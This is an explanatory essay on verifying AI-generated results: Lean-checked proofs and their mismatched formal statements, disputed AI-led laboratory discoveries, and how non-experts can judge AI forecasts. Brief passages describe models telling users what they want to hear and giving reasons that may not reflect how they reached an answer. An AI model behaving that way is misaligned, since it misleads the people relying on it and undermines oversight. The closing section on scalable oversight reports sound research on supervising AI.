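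For the formalised results, someone still had to compare the formal statements with the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that they matched. Xie (2026) points out in *What the Machine Invented* that OpenAI's own catalogue marked the review status as "unchecked". Xie then surveyed 38 of the most prominent problems, using AI to read the manuscripts and the formal files, and recorded formal proofs of the main result for 19 of them. In 17 of those, the formal statement appeared to match the problem. One of the other two covered only a special case, and the statement of the other was not inspected. This is encouraging, but Xie did not run any of the proofs through Lean, and a reading by AI does not supply the missing independent human confirmation.

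How much a missing confirmation matters depends on the statement. The most celebrated October result proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the function. Anyone who knows the subject can read it, and many people had used that definition before OpenAI did. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the check.

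Other statements need closer reading. Qiu and colleagues found that the formal version of an October manuscript leaves out the condition that a geometric object must be two-dimensional. OpenAI acknowledges this in its documentation, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would not know.

### Novelty, credit and importance

In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that a model had solved ten open problems posed by Erdős. Within days, mathematicians pointed out that the solutions were already in the literature, and OpenAI withdrew the claim. The model had found old papers that solved problems listed as open in a public database of Erdős problems, where "open" meant only that the maintainer did not know of a solution.

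A proof checker would not have prevented this mistake, because it would accept a formal proof of a theorem from 1960 as readily as a formal proof of a new one. The model's searches were useful, since mathematicians want to know if a problem they are working on has already been solved. But the announcement described a literature search as a discovery, and people who knew the field had to correct it.

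A result can also be new while its main ideas come from someone else. For ten of the 38 October problems surveyed, Xie identifies closely related earlier work that the manuscript did not cite, the most recent of it from 2026. Xie also cautions that where the survey found no earlier version of an idea, the search may simply have missed it, for example in a Russian paper from the 1980s or an unpublished talk.

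Citation was better in August. OpenAI credited two existing formalisation projects that it had built on, and one chapter mentions a mathematician who had independently disproved the same conjecture. The people preparing the release chose to include these credits. Lean doesn't check for them, and it will accept a correct proof that doesn't name whoever first proved its lemmas.

Importance is a matter of opinion, and mathematicians' opinions can depend on things that a formal proof leaves out. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that several of the experts OpenAI consulted in May thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been far richer mathematically than a counterexample. Such a proof would have needed new ideas about why points cannot do better than the grid, whereas a counterexample only has to show that they can. A proof checker would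 have treated the two in the same way. Lean also played no part in one mathematician's assessment of the October release, quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), that a human with such a result would win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, "no questions asked".

AI systems can help with all of this. They can search the literature, and Xie's survey used them to pick out the new ideas in the manuscripts. Unlike a kernel's result on correctness, though, their answers are opinions that somebody may need to check.

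### Proofs that nobody can read through

Mathematicians argued about machine-checked results long before AI systems could produce them. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether every map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake.

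Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some map needs five colours and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that replacing any of these arrangements with something smaller would give a smaller map that still needs five colours. That contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could have checked all the cases by hand.

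In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. In his view a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it from beginning to end and see that it is right. For a crucial part of this proof, mathematicians had only a computer's report that every case had worked. They believed the report because they trusted the machine and the program, much as a physicist trusts an instrument. Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians now knew a theorem partly by experiment.

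Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied that surveying is how people check a proof and has no bearing on whether it is one. A proof too long for people to read can still be a proof, and a computer extends what they can check, as a telescope extends what they can see. Trusting a long proof on paper also means trusting its readers' attention, which is fallible. Kempe's proof supports Teller's view, since people could survey it and still took eleven years to find the error.

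But part of Tymoczko's worry was reasonable in 1979, because Appel and Haken's program was written for this one problem and could have had bugs. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of that worry by formalising the whole theorem in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. His formal proof includes a proof that the case-checking program works correctly. A sceptic now has to doubt Coq's kernel, which mathematicians and computer scientists use for many other proofs, rather than a program that few people have studied.

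Gonthier's work did not help anyone understand why four colours are enough. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem's truth and reflected a continuing wish to understand the proof. If Thurston was right, even a perfect checker would not have satisfied the critics. The four-colour theorem has been verified, but people understand the proof's overall strategy far better than its individual cases.

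Formalising a short proof can make it unreadable. The OpenAI proof about unit distances is 18 pages in prose, but Epoch AI, a research group, reports that a later Lean version has 1.2 million lines. Most of them were needed because the proof uses a deep theorem that nobody had formalised before. Xie notes that the formal version of one October result, on how much memory computers save by using random choices, uses scrambled names for its definitions and lemmas. The names don't affect the kernel's check, but they make the proof much harder for a person to follow.

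A proof can be both checked by a computer and understood by people, as happened with the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed it in 2009. It implies that a quantum computer cannot usually answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture with a research system that ran an unreleased Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day. The proof checker Lean accepted a formal version, and Aaronson reported on his blog that human experts had also gone through the argument and understood it.

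The experts' reading added little to the certainty that the steps are valid, but it gave other researchers an argument they can explain, teach and try to adapt to other problems. Aaronson was also well placed to say whether the theorem was the one he and Ambainis had in mind. Nobody can read the whole proof of the four-colour theorem, because it has too many cases. Most AI-written proofs of ordinary length could be both checked by machine and read by people, and whether the reading is worth the effort depends on how much people value understanding the proof.

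### When machines do the formalising

Until recently, formalising a research proof took so much work that people rarely did it. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed that others formalise one of his own proofs to make sure it was correct. Lee recounts that a large group of contributors finished in July 2022, 19 months later. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes how Armstrong and collaborators used AI to formalise a 145-page paper in about 36 hours. The formalisation has 270,000 lines, or nearly 1,900 for each page of the paper.

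Formalisation is spreading to whole fields of mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that a team of Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in September 2026, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages and that no single person had fully understood. Along the way, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. In November, Lean also accepted a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott had announced the proof in 2013 and then repaired it, but it was more than 500 pages long, which was a lot for anyone to check.

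In these cases a machine did a job that human reviewers had done incompletely or not at all. Automatic formalisation also removes the main practical objection to asking for a formal proof, that writing one took more work than the result was worth. If formalisation takes two days, a journal could reasonably expect authors to supply a formal proof, and referees could concentrate on whether the paper is new and interesting.

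It also makes the remaining human task larger in one respect. A single theorem has one main statement, but a formalised textbook has thousands of definitions and theorems, and an error in any definition changes the meaning of everything that uses that definition. In May 2026 Meta published what it described as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors. Experts were satisfied with the later work by Anthropic and Axiom, but they had to examine it to reach that judgement.

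A larger library helps in the long run. Once a definition is in Mathlib, many people read it and thousands of later theorems depend on it, so a mistake is likely to show up. Authors who can use it do not need to write their own, which is why nine lines were enough for the result about the zeta function. Readers need to be most careful with definitions that an AI system wrote for one project and nobody else has used.

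AI systems can also compare formal statements with the originals. Qiu and colleagues tested six language models on 197 cases from 18 projects. In 110 cases, the formal statement did not match the informal one. This share was high because the researchers had looked for statements that developers later changed. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7 per cent of the time, misjudging 34 cases. This score is hard to interpret because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had proposed the reference answers, and a person reviewed only the uncertain ones. The two models may share some mistakes, which the test would count as correct answers.

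For now, a model's approval of a statement is much weaker evidence than a kernel's approval of a proof. The public leaderboard on Lean's website reflects this difference. New problems go through a careful review before they join the list, while a program checks the solutions.

Models will probably get better at this comparison, and for famous problems they may need very little human help. The unit distance problem has been in print since 1946, so a model can compare a formal version with dozens of published ones. A new question is harder, because only the person who asked it can settle what it means. For the delivery vans, a model could point out that the formal guarantee ignores one-way streets, but the company would have to decide whether that matters in its city.

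## Can experiments settle AI claims about the physical world without expert judgement?

An experiment can settle a narrow claim, such as whether one protein sticks to another, with little expert judgement. Broader claims, such as what an enzyme does in a living cell, usually need someone who knows the field to decide what to measure and what the measurement means. In three prominent cases between 2023 and 2026, researchers reported discoveries by AI systems and supported them with laboratory results, but other specialists disputed all three.

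### Why an experiment is a weaker check than a proof

The proof assistant Lean either accepts a finished proof or rejects it, and anyone who repeats the check gets the same answer. Experiments are slower, and their results are less clear-cut. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where an AI system can test huge numbers of candidates at almost no cost, with biomedicine, where every test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is fairly quick, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*.

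Results also vary by chance. Suppose an AI system's routes cut the delivery vans' fuel use by 8 per cent, but a van's daily fuel use varies by about 20 per cent with weather, traffic and load. The company would need roughly 100 van-days on the new routes and 100 on the old ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the saving. Chance can also make a useless method look good. If scientists accept a one-in-twenty risk that a useless method will pass a trial, and an AI system proposes a thousand useless methods, about 50 will pass. Repeating the trial with those 50 would leave two or three.

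Someone also has to decide what would count against the claim, such as whether it has failed if the vans save 3 per cent instead of 8, or if half the drivers ignored the new routes. When a prediction fails, the theory may be wrong, but so may the instrument or an assumption that nobody wrote down. Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026), in *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, illustrate such an assumption with a gym, where 40 plus 40 can equal 100 because the bar's weight also counts.

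Similar mistakes are easy to make with biological data. Anthropic, writing about AI agents in biology, lists examples such as treating a partial genome as complete or confusing the names of a virus's segments. After such a mistake, the conclusion can be wrong even if every later calculation is correct.

### An enzyme that passed its test

In 2023 a team at KAIST, a South Korean university, published DeepECtransformer, a deep-learning model that predicts which chemical reaction an enzyme speeds up. The team trained it on millions of enzymes, then applied it to genes of unknown function in the bacterium *E. coli*, and it made predictions for about 450 of them. The researchers tested three of the proteins encoded by these genes in the laboratory, and all three showed the predicted activity.

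Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, already knew one of the three proteins, YciO, well. The model had predicted that it does the same job as TsaC, a protein that helps cells translate their genes accurately. The two proteins are similar and probably have a common ancestor. But *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when it has YciO, so YciO cannot be doing TsaC's job. The activity the KAIST team had measured in YciO was also more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's.

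The experiment may have been done correctly, but it showed that YciO can carry out the reaction very weakly in a test tube, while the prediction was about YciO's biological function. To notice the difference, a reader had to know how active TsaC normally is and what happens to cells that lack it. A non-expert who saw "predicted activity confirmed" would have had no reason to look further.

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues then checked the other predictions one by one against published research and several databases. They found that 135 of the functions were not new, because UniProt, the public database that had supplied the training data, already listed them. Another 148 were suspiciously repetitive, with the same very specific function given to as many as 12 different genes, which makes little biological sense in a single bacterium. Together, these 283 made up more than 60 per cent of the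 predictions. The model also predicted that one gene helps to make mycothiol, a substance that *E. coli* does not produce.

A non-expert could have caught some of these problems. Looking up 450 genes in a public database takes patience but little knowledge of biology, and a short program can count how often each function appears. Current AI agents could do both. The YciO error was harder to catch, and it was in one of the few predictions that had laboratory support.

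The three tests also gave little evidence about the rest of the list. Even if half of all the predictions had been wrong, three chosen at random would all have been right one time in eight. And the sample was not random, because the researchers chose which proteins to test.

### Forty-one materials in seventeen days

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic materials. Its software chooses a recipe, robots mix the powders and heat them in a furnace, and an X-ray instrument examines the product. If too little of the target compound has formed, the software tries another recipe. The targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable but nobody was known to have made. According to an essay on AI by Uzwyshyn, the laboratory attempted 58 compounds in seventeen days and produced 41. Its developers announced the results in *Nature* in November 2023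 and described the 41 compounds as new.

The hard part was identifying what the robots had made. X-rays scatter from a crystal at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each compound gives a characteristic pattern of peaks. A-Lab's software compared the measured patterns with calculated ones and estimated how much of the target compound each powder contained.

Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the identifications. In early 2024, Palgrave, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and colleagues published a reanalysis concluding that A-Lab had not made any new materials. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with a disordered structure.

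In the predicted crystals, each element had its own positions, whereas in a disordered crystal two elements share the same positions at random. The difference is like that between a full chessboard on which black and white pieces alternate and the same board with the pieces shuffled. The grid is the same in both, so the strongest X-ray peaks are in nearly the same places. The ordered crystal should also produce some weak extra peaks, which a chemist who suspects disorder will look for. The calculations that supplied the targets did not include disorder, because modelling it takes a lot of computation.

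Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data more carefully, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which mixed, heated and measured without help, but not of the claim that the materials were new, which depended on the analysis.

Identifying the compound was therefore the step that needed judgement. A non-expert would probably have missed the problem, because the software reported a match and most of the predicted peaks were there. A search for known compounds of the same elements could have raised some doubts, but deciding whether a weak peak is absent or hidden by noise takes experience with real patterns.

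Uzwyshyn regards the dispute as science working as it should. The correction came within weeks, compared with decades for Walter Adams's flawed measurement of the gravitational redshift. But it relied on outside chemists willing to reanalyse dozens of the laboratory's samples. The laboratory reported more than two successes a day, and few groups could keep checking results at that rate for a year.

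AI systems may be able to take over more of this work. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a two-sentence prompt and a contract laboratory's raw data, of the kind chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. Within 23 minutes the model had put the purity at 96.4 per cent, close to the laboratory's figure of 96.33. The agreement is impressive, but the analysis was routine, and the result doesn't show whether the model would have suspected disorder in A-Lab's crystals when the software's answer looked satisfactory.

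### A row of repeats in viral DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found a previously undescribed system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call it ART in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. It consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, a neighbouring partner gene, and a row of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long. Biologists already knew of the enzyme, but the agents noticed the combination, and in particular the repeats. Biologists also first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing method, as an unusual row of repeats.

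*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists asked AI agents to find new systems built around this type of enzyme in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The search then ran for 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions without human input. For each task, one agent did the work and another reviewed it. The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read. An agent found ART outside the main search, when it noticed a repeating pattern in the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar.

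The agents made some of the judgements in this case themselves. Yoon and colleagues point out that ordinary software for searching genomes sorts its finds by features that someone has chosen in advance, so it misses other oddities. Biologists have had to look for those themselves. Here an agent looked for them, and people assessed the 19 reports that remained.

Laboratory work then supported part of the account. Anthropic's scientists found that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNA molecules. According to Constantin, these made up as much as 8 per cent of one phage's RNA fifteen minutes after infection, in published data. A virus that makes this much of a molecule probably uses it. But the team had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and nobody knew what ART does. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) notes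 that there was no evidence of gene editing, although Anthropic's chief executive had suggested that ART could be a new way to edit genes.

Biologists disagreed about how important this was. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing". MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which another biologist wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The history of CRISPR supports both views. Researchers in Japan described its repeats in 1987, and an experiment first showed in 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses. The original observation was essential, but for the twenty years in between nobody could have said how important it was.

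Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the pattern. "It is essentially the same finding," he said, as quoted by Recul. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies it, but Mestre has stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

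Mestre does not allege deliberate copying. He thinks it more likely that the search drew on more human direction and earlier knowledge than the word "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes its scientists' contribution as "only high-level direction". Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

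No experiment on ART could show who saw it first, because the repeats look the same whoever finds them. The agent's literature search could not have shown it either, since Mestre's work was unpublished. A specialist was hardly better placed than a non-expert to settle this question. Zhang could judge whether the pattern was interesting, but only a few people in Copenhagen could have said they had already seen it, and outsiders still cannot compare the two sets of evidence.

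### Proposals that the laboratory confirmed

Other AI proposals have done well in the laboratory. Co-Scientist, a Google system described in a 2025 preprint and a 2026 *Nature* paper, uses several agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In one test, Gary Peltz of Stanford University used it to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. It suggested three kinds of drug that change how cells package and read their DNA. Peltz's team tested them on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells, in which a chemical signal had triggered scarring. Two of the three reduced the scarring without poisoning the tissue. Neither of the two drug candidates that Peltz had chosen himself worked.

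Two out of three is a good result for hypotheses that took little effort to produce. It is weaker evidence on whether Co-Scientist chooses better than Peltz does. If the two successes had fallen at random among the five candidates, there would be a 30% chance that both were Co-Scientist's. Results in organoids also may not hold in patients. A non-expert could see whether the scarring shrank, but a specialist had to build the organoids and judge how far to trust them.

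A second test used a question that researchers had already answered. José Penadés and Tiago Costa at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between distantly related bacteria. Their finding, then unpublished, was that the parasites build their own shells but take tails from various phages. Given the same question, Co-Scientist ranked that explanation first after two days. The researchers could check the answer just by reading it, because they had already done the experiments. The test was made a little easier by a paper the group had published in 2023 on how these parasites take phage tails, which Co-Scientist had access to.

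In the dispute over ART, as with Co-Scientist, an AI system reached a conclusion that biologists say they had already reached in unpublished work. For Co-Scientist, the match was evidence that the hypothesis was right. If Mestre's account is correct, the match with his work is similar evidence that the ART pattern is real, and also a reason to deny that it was new.

Anthropic reports that Claude models designed successful binders for 14 of 15 targets. A binder is a small protein that latches tightly onto a chosen target, and many modern drugs work this way. Between 22 and 35 per cent of Claude's designs bound, compared with a typical rate in the field that the company puts at 10 to 15 per cent. At these rates, a laboratory has to make roughly three to five of Claude's designs for each one that works, rather than the usual seven to ten. The comparison is rough because the typical figure comes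 from other projects with other targets.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two firms outside Anthropic, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the designed proteins and measured whether they bound. Making and testing the proteins still takes weeks, however quickly the software works. Adaptyv runs the measurements in an automated laboratory, and it published the sequences and the data so that others can examine them.

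Binding needed less interpretation than the other claims because the question was specific. Somebody had named the target before the test, the measurement was standard, and a design that did not bind had clearly failed. With YciO, by contrast, the researchers measured one thing and claimed another. The same mistake is possible with binders if someone concludes that a design will work as a drug because it binds, and catching that would again take someone who knows how drugs fail.

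### Letting Lean check the reasoning

Medvedev and colleagues, chemists at the Zelinsky Institute in Moscow, propose having Lean check the reasoning in a scientific argument while a person checks its assumptions. An AI agent receives a question in ordinary language, writes a mathematical model of the problem, lists its assumptions and derives an answer with a formal proof. Once Lean accepts the proof, the system extracts the assumptions and the conclusion and shows them to the researcher. If the researcher rejects any of them, the agent revises its work.

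They tried this on four simple problems. Two agents, one running Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the other GPT-6.1 Sol, worked separately on each. The agents had to predict the next ball from a box, estimate the number of fish in a simulated lake, decide when to add salt to water so that it boils sooner, and work out how long a cup of coffee takes to cool from 90 to 60 degrees.

| Task | Lines for the person to read (Claude) | Lines of proof (Claude) | Lines for the person to read (GPT) | Lines of proof (GPT) |
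|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls in a box | 23 | 363 | 24 | 289 |
| Fish in a lake | 97 | 428 | 39 | 207 |
| Salt in water | 41 | 329 | 27 | 273 |
| Cooling coffee | 25 | 115 | 16 | 273 |

The researcher had to read at most 97 lines, in a case where the whole proof had 428. In most cases, the researcher had to read between 16 and 41. These counts understate the work, because the researcher had to read the assumptions as Lean code and went through up to six rounds of review on a single task.

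They were also the hard lines. Both coffee agents assumed that the coffee loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than the room. With the room at 20 degrees, the coffee starts 70 degrees warmer and has to get down to 40 degrees warmer, which takes

$$t = \frac{\ln(70/40)}{k}$$

where *k* depends on the cup. Claude's agent assumed that the mug itself stores no heat and arrived at about 22 minutes. GPT's agent included the mug and arrived at 30 to 32 minutes. Lean accepted both proofs, and both were valid. Medvedev and colleagues count both answers as correct, which is fair, since the agents were free to choose the cup. But anyone who wants to know about a particular cup of coffee has to know that mugs store heat, or use a thermometer.

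Medvedev and colleagues conclude that people cannot delegate approving the assumptions to a machine. Their four tasks show that a person can do this by reading a small part of the proof, but they don't test the conclusion, because nobody gave the same lines to another AI system to see whether it would approve worse assumptions. The method does establish that approving the assumptions requires judgement, whether a person or a machine exercises it.

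### Ten black balls

Some judgement has to remain because Lean uses deduction, whereas most science also involves induction, which means drawing a general conclusion from a limited number of observations. Deduction from true assumptions always leads to a true conclusion, but induction can lead to a false one even when the observations are correct. A theory may predict every result so far and still be false, because a different theory can predict the same results.

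In the ball problem, someone draws ten balls from a box of 50, and all ten are black. The proof assistant Lean cannot prove that every ball in the box is black, because the draws are consistent with any number of black balls from 10 to 50. Even after 49 black balls, the last one could be white.

Lean can check a claim about the probability that every ball in the box is black, but only if someone adds an assumption about how such boxes vary. The agents knew that, across similar boxes, the fraction of black balls had a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both assumed that the fractions follow a smooth curve called a beta-binomial distribution, and proved that the next ball has a 313/384 (about 82 per cent) chance of being black. Under the same assumption, the probability that every ball in the box is black is about 0.4 per cent.

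Now suppose the factory makes only three kinds of box. Out of every 32 boxes, 9 contain 30 black balls, 22 contain 40, and one contains 50. The mean and standard deviation are the same as before. The probability of drawing ten black balls in a row is about 0.003 from the first kind, 0.083 from the second and 1 from the third. Multiplying each probability by the number of boxes of that kind gives weights of about 0.03, 1.82 and 1. These add up to about 2.84, and the all-black box accounts for 1 of that, so the probability that the box is all black is about 35 per cent.

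The same ten balls therefore support "all the balls are black" more than eighty times as strongly on one assumption as on the other. Lean would accept a correct proof of either figure, because each proof shows only what the probability is if the boxes vary in a certain way. To find out how the boxes vary, someone has to look at more boxes or ask the factory.

More data usually helps. After 45 black balls, the two assumptions would lead to much more similar conclusions about the box. But a scientific theory normally covers cases that nobody can observe, such as next year's patients or stars too distant to measure. No amount of data about the observed cases proves that the unobserved ones are like them.

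In the fish task, the uncertain assumption was how easily an observer detects a fish. The average estimate from Claude's agent was about 5,900 fish under its central assumption, about 2,800 if fish were easier to detect, and about 17,000 if they were harder to detect. The person approving the assumptions has to know something about counting fish to choose between these.

Medvedev and colleagues suggest that experts could certify common assumptions once and store them in shared databases, much as mathematicians share definitions in Mathlib. This would save a lot of repeated work on assumptions such as the heat capacity of water. It would help less with fish detection rates, because a rate that an expert has certified for one lake may be wrong for a muddier one.

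## How can people judge claims that neither proof nor experiment can settle?

People can judge such claims by looking at who makes them, including how often that source has been right before. They can also have AI systems criticise one another until the disagreement comes down to points a non-expert can check. Both approaches help, but people who used them in experiments still got many answers wrong, and both become much less reliable if the AI system has a reason to mislead.

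Claims of this kind include theories of why a war began, long-range forecasts, and much research on whether future AI systems will be safe. Suppose the delivery company asks an AI system whether to build a depot that will pay for itself only if vans still deliver most parcels in 2045. The system writes a 40-page report, predicting that drones will have replaced vans for most deliveries by then. Lean cannot check a forecast, and the company cannot wait until 2045 to decide. The manager who has to make the decision has much less information about drones to draw on than the system does.

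### Choosing between two experts

The manager asks a second AI system, which predicts that vans will still dominate. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He calls most steps in an expert's argument esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. But the novice may have five other kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

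A novice who cannot follow an argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He is more cautious about quick, smooth answers, because coaching can produce them. Such answers are almost no evidence of expertise when they come from a language model, which produces them whether it is right or wrong. The manager would have to tell a real answer to an objection from a fluent evasion, which can itself take expertise.

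Agreement among experts is good evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose two experts are each right three times out of four on yes-or-no questions. A manager who starts undecided should be 75 per cent confident after one of them says yes. If the other independently says yes too, confidence should rise to 90 per cent. If the other is a devoted follower who repeats whatever the first one says, it should stay at 75 per cent, and a thousand more followers would add nothing. Goldman shows that expert Y's agreement with expert X adds support for a hypothesis *H* only if

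$$P(\text{Y believes } H \mid \text{X believes } H,\ H \text{ is true}) > P(\text{Y believes } H \mid \text{X believes } H,\ H \text{ is false})$$

In words, Y must be less likely to go along with X when X is wrong.

In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady replies that opinions which are not independent can sometimes add support, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. For instance, a follower might have had good reasons for choosing this leader over others. That is little help with language models, which did not choose their training text and often share much of it. In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model's 89.55 per cent, because the strongest models shared most of their mistakes. If both of the manager's systems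 had predicted drones, the second prediction might have added very little support.

Goldman regards credentials as another form of agreement, because a degree shows that established experts approved of someone's training. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a benchmark score. But most benchmarks need known answers, so a high score is weak evidence that the system is right about a question nobody can answer yet.

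Interests matter because they can distort even sincere opinions. In a review of studies of new cancer drugs that Goldman cites, 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. An AI system has no salary to protect, but developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which can reward telling people what they want to hear. The manager can test for this more easily than with a human consultant, by sounding keen to build the depot in one fresh conversation and keen to avoid it in another. If the forecast changes, it depends partly on what the manager seems to want.

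Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them because a statement that only experts can judge now may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2001, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't.

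An AI system can build up a track record much faster than a person, because it can make thousands of forecasts about next month. But accurate forecasts of next month's parcel volumes are weak evidence that the system can predict how drones will be used in 2045, and no language model has existed long enough for anyone to check its twenty-year forecasts. Observation may never settle some claims, such as a theory of why a war began.

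### Deferring to a system without checking its reasons

If a system has an excellent record on the relevant kind of question, the manager could simply believe it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses the strongest version of this idea, preemptionism, which holds that the system's answer should replace the user's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them.

The main argument for preemptionism is about accuracy. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions the system is right 90 per cent of the time and the user 60 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the system is right about 86 per cent of the time. A user who sometimes overrules it, without being able to tell when it is wrong, is therefore right less often than one who always defers.

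An experiment by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, supports this. They gave 192 non-experts four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an OpenAI model from 2023 as much as they liked, and knew that it was usually but not always right. The model's direct answers were right on three of each person's four questions. Participants scored 55 per cent before using the model and 71 per cent afterwards, slightly below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

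Lange rejects preemptionism for three reasons. First, a system can miss something the user knows, and its past success may lead the user to assume it has missed nothing. Second, people who get most of their information through AI systems may find it hard to notice when those systems are misleading them. Third, a doctor who accepts a bare diagnosis from a machine gives up medical reasons without getting any in return. This last objection is weaker for current language models, which readily give reasons, although those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

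In Lange's own view, the system's answer should carry a lot of weight without replacing what the user knows. Users should normally defer, but should hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistake.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the system probably did not consider.

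The manager might know, for example, that the city is privately planning to ban drones from its centre. That would be a good reason to discount the forecast, no matter how good the system's record is.

AI systems usually fail the first condition for deference on the claims in this section, because nobody has tested them on twenty-year forecasts or on theories that no evidence can settle. Preemptionists face the same difficulty, because their argument also starts from a known record of reliability. The two views differ on how to treat a well-tested medical system, but neither is a reason for the manager to believe the drone forecast on trust.

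### Critique

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways to choose between experts: assessing the issue oneself and assessing how reliable the experts are. Goldman and his successors chose to assess the experts' reliability because novices are bad at assessing the issue. Researchers in scalable oversight, who study how to supervise AI systems on work that people could not evaluate unaided, are trying to make the issue itself easier to assess.

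In critique, one model checks another's work for errors. It might flag that the drone forecast assumes a payload of ten kilograms, while the figure in the cited study is three. The manager can check this by looking up the number in the study, which takes a few minutes and no knowledge of drones. Without the critique, the manager might have had to check every source in a 40-page report to find the error. This fits Nie and colleagues' finding that judging one alleged error is easier than judging a whole solution.

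*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an early result in which people found about 50 per cent more flaws in text summaries when they read a model's critiques than when they worked unaided. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested critiques on a harder task, in which 32 graduates answered difficult multiple-choice questions from Chinese school mathematics exams. The participants got 44 per cent right unaided and 69 per cent right when they could compare two worked answers from a language model, which itself got 63 per cent right. When they could also read the model's critiques of those answers, they got 70 per cent right, a gain of one question in 64.

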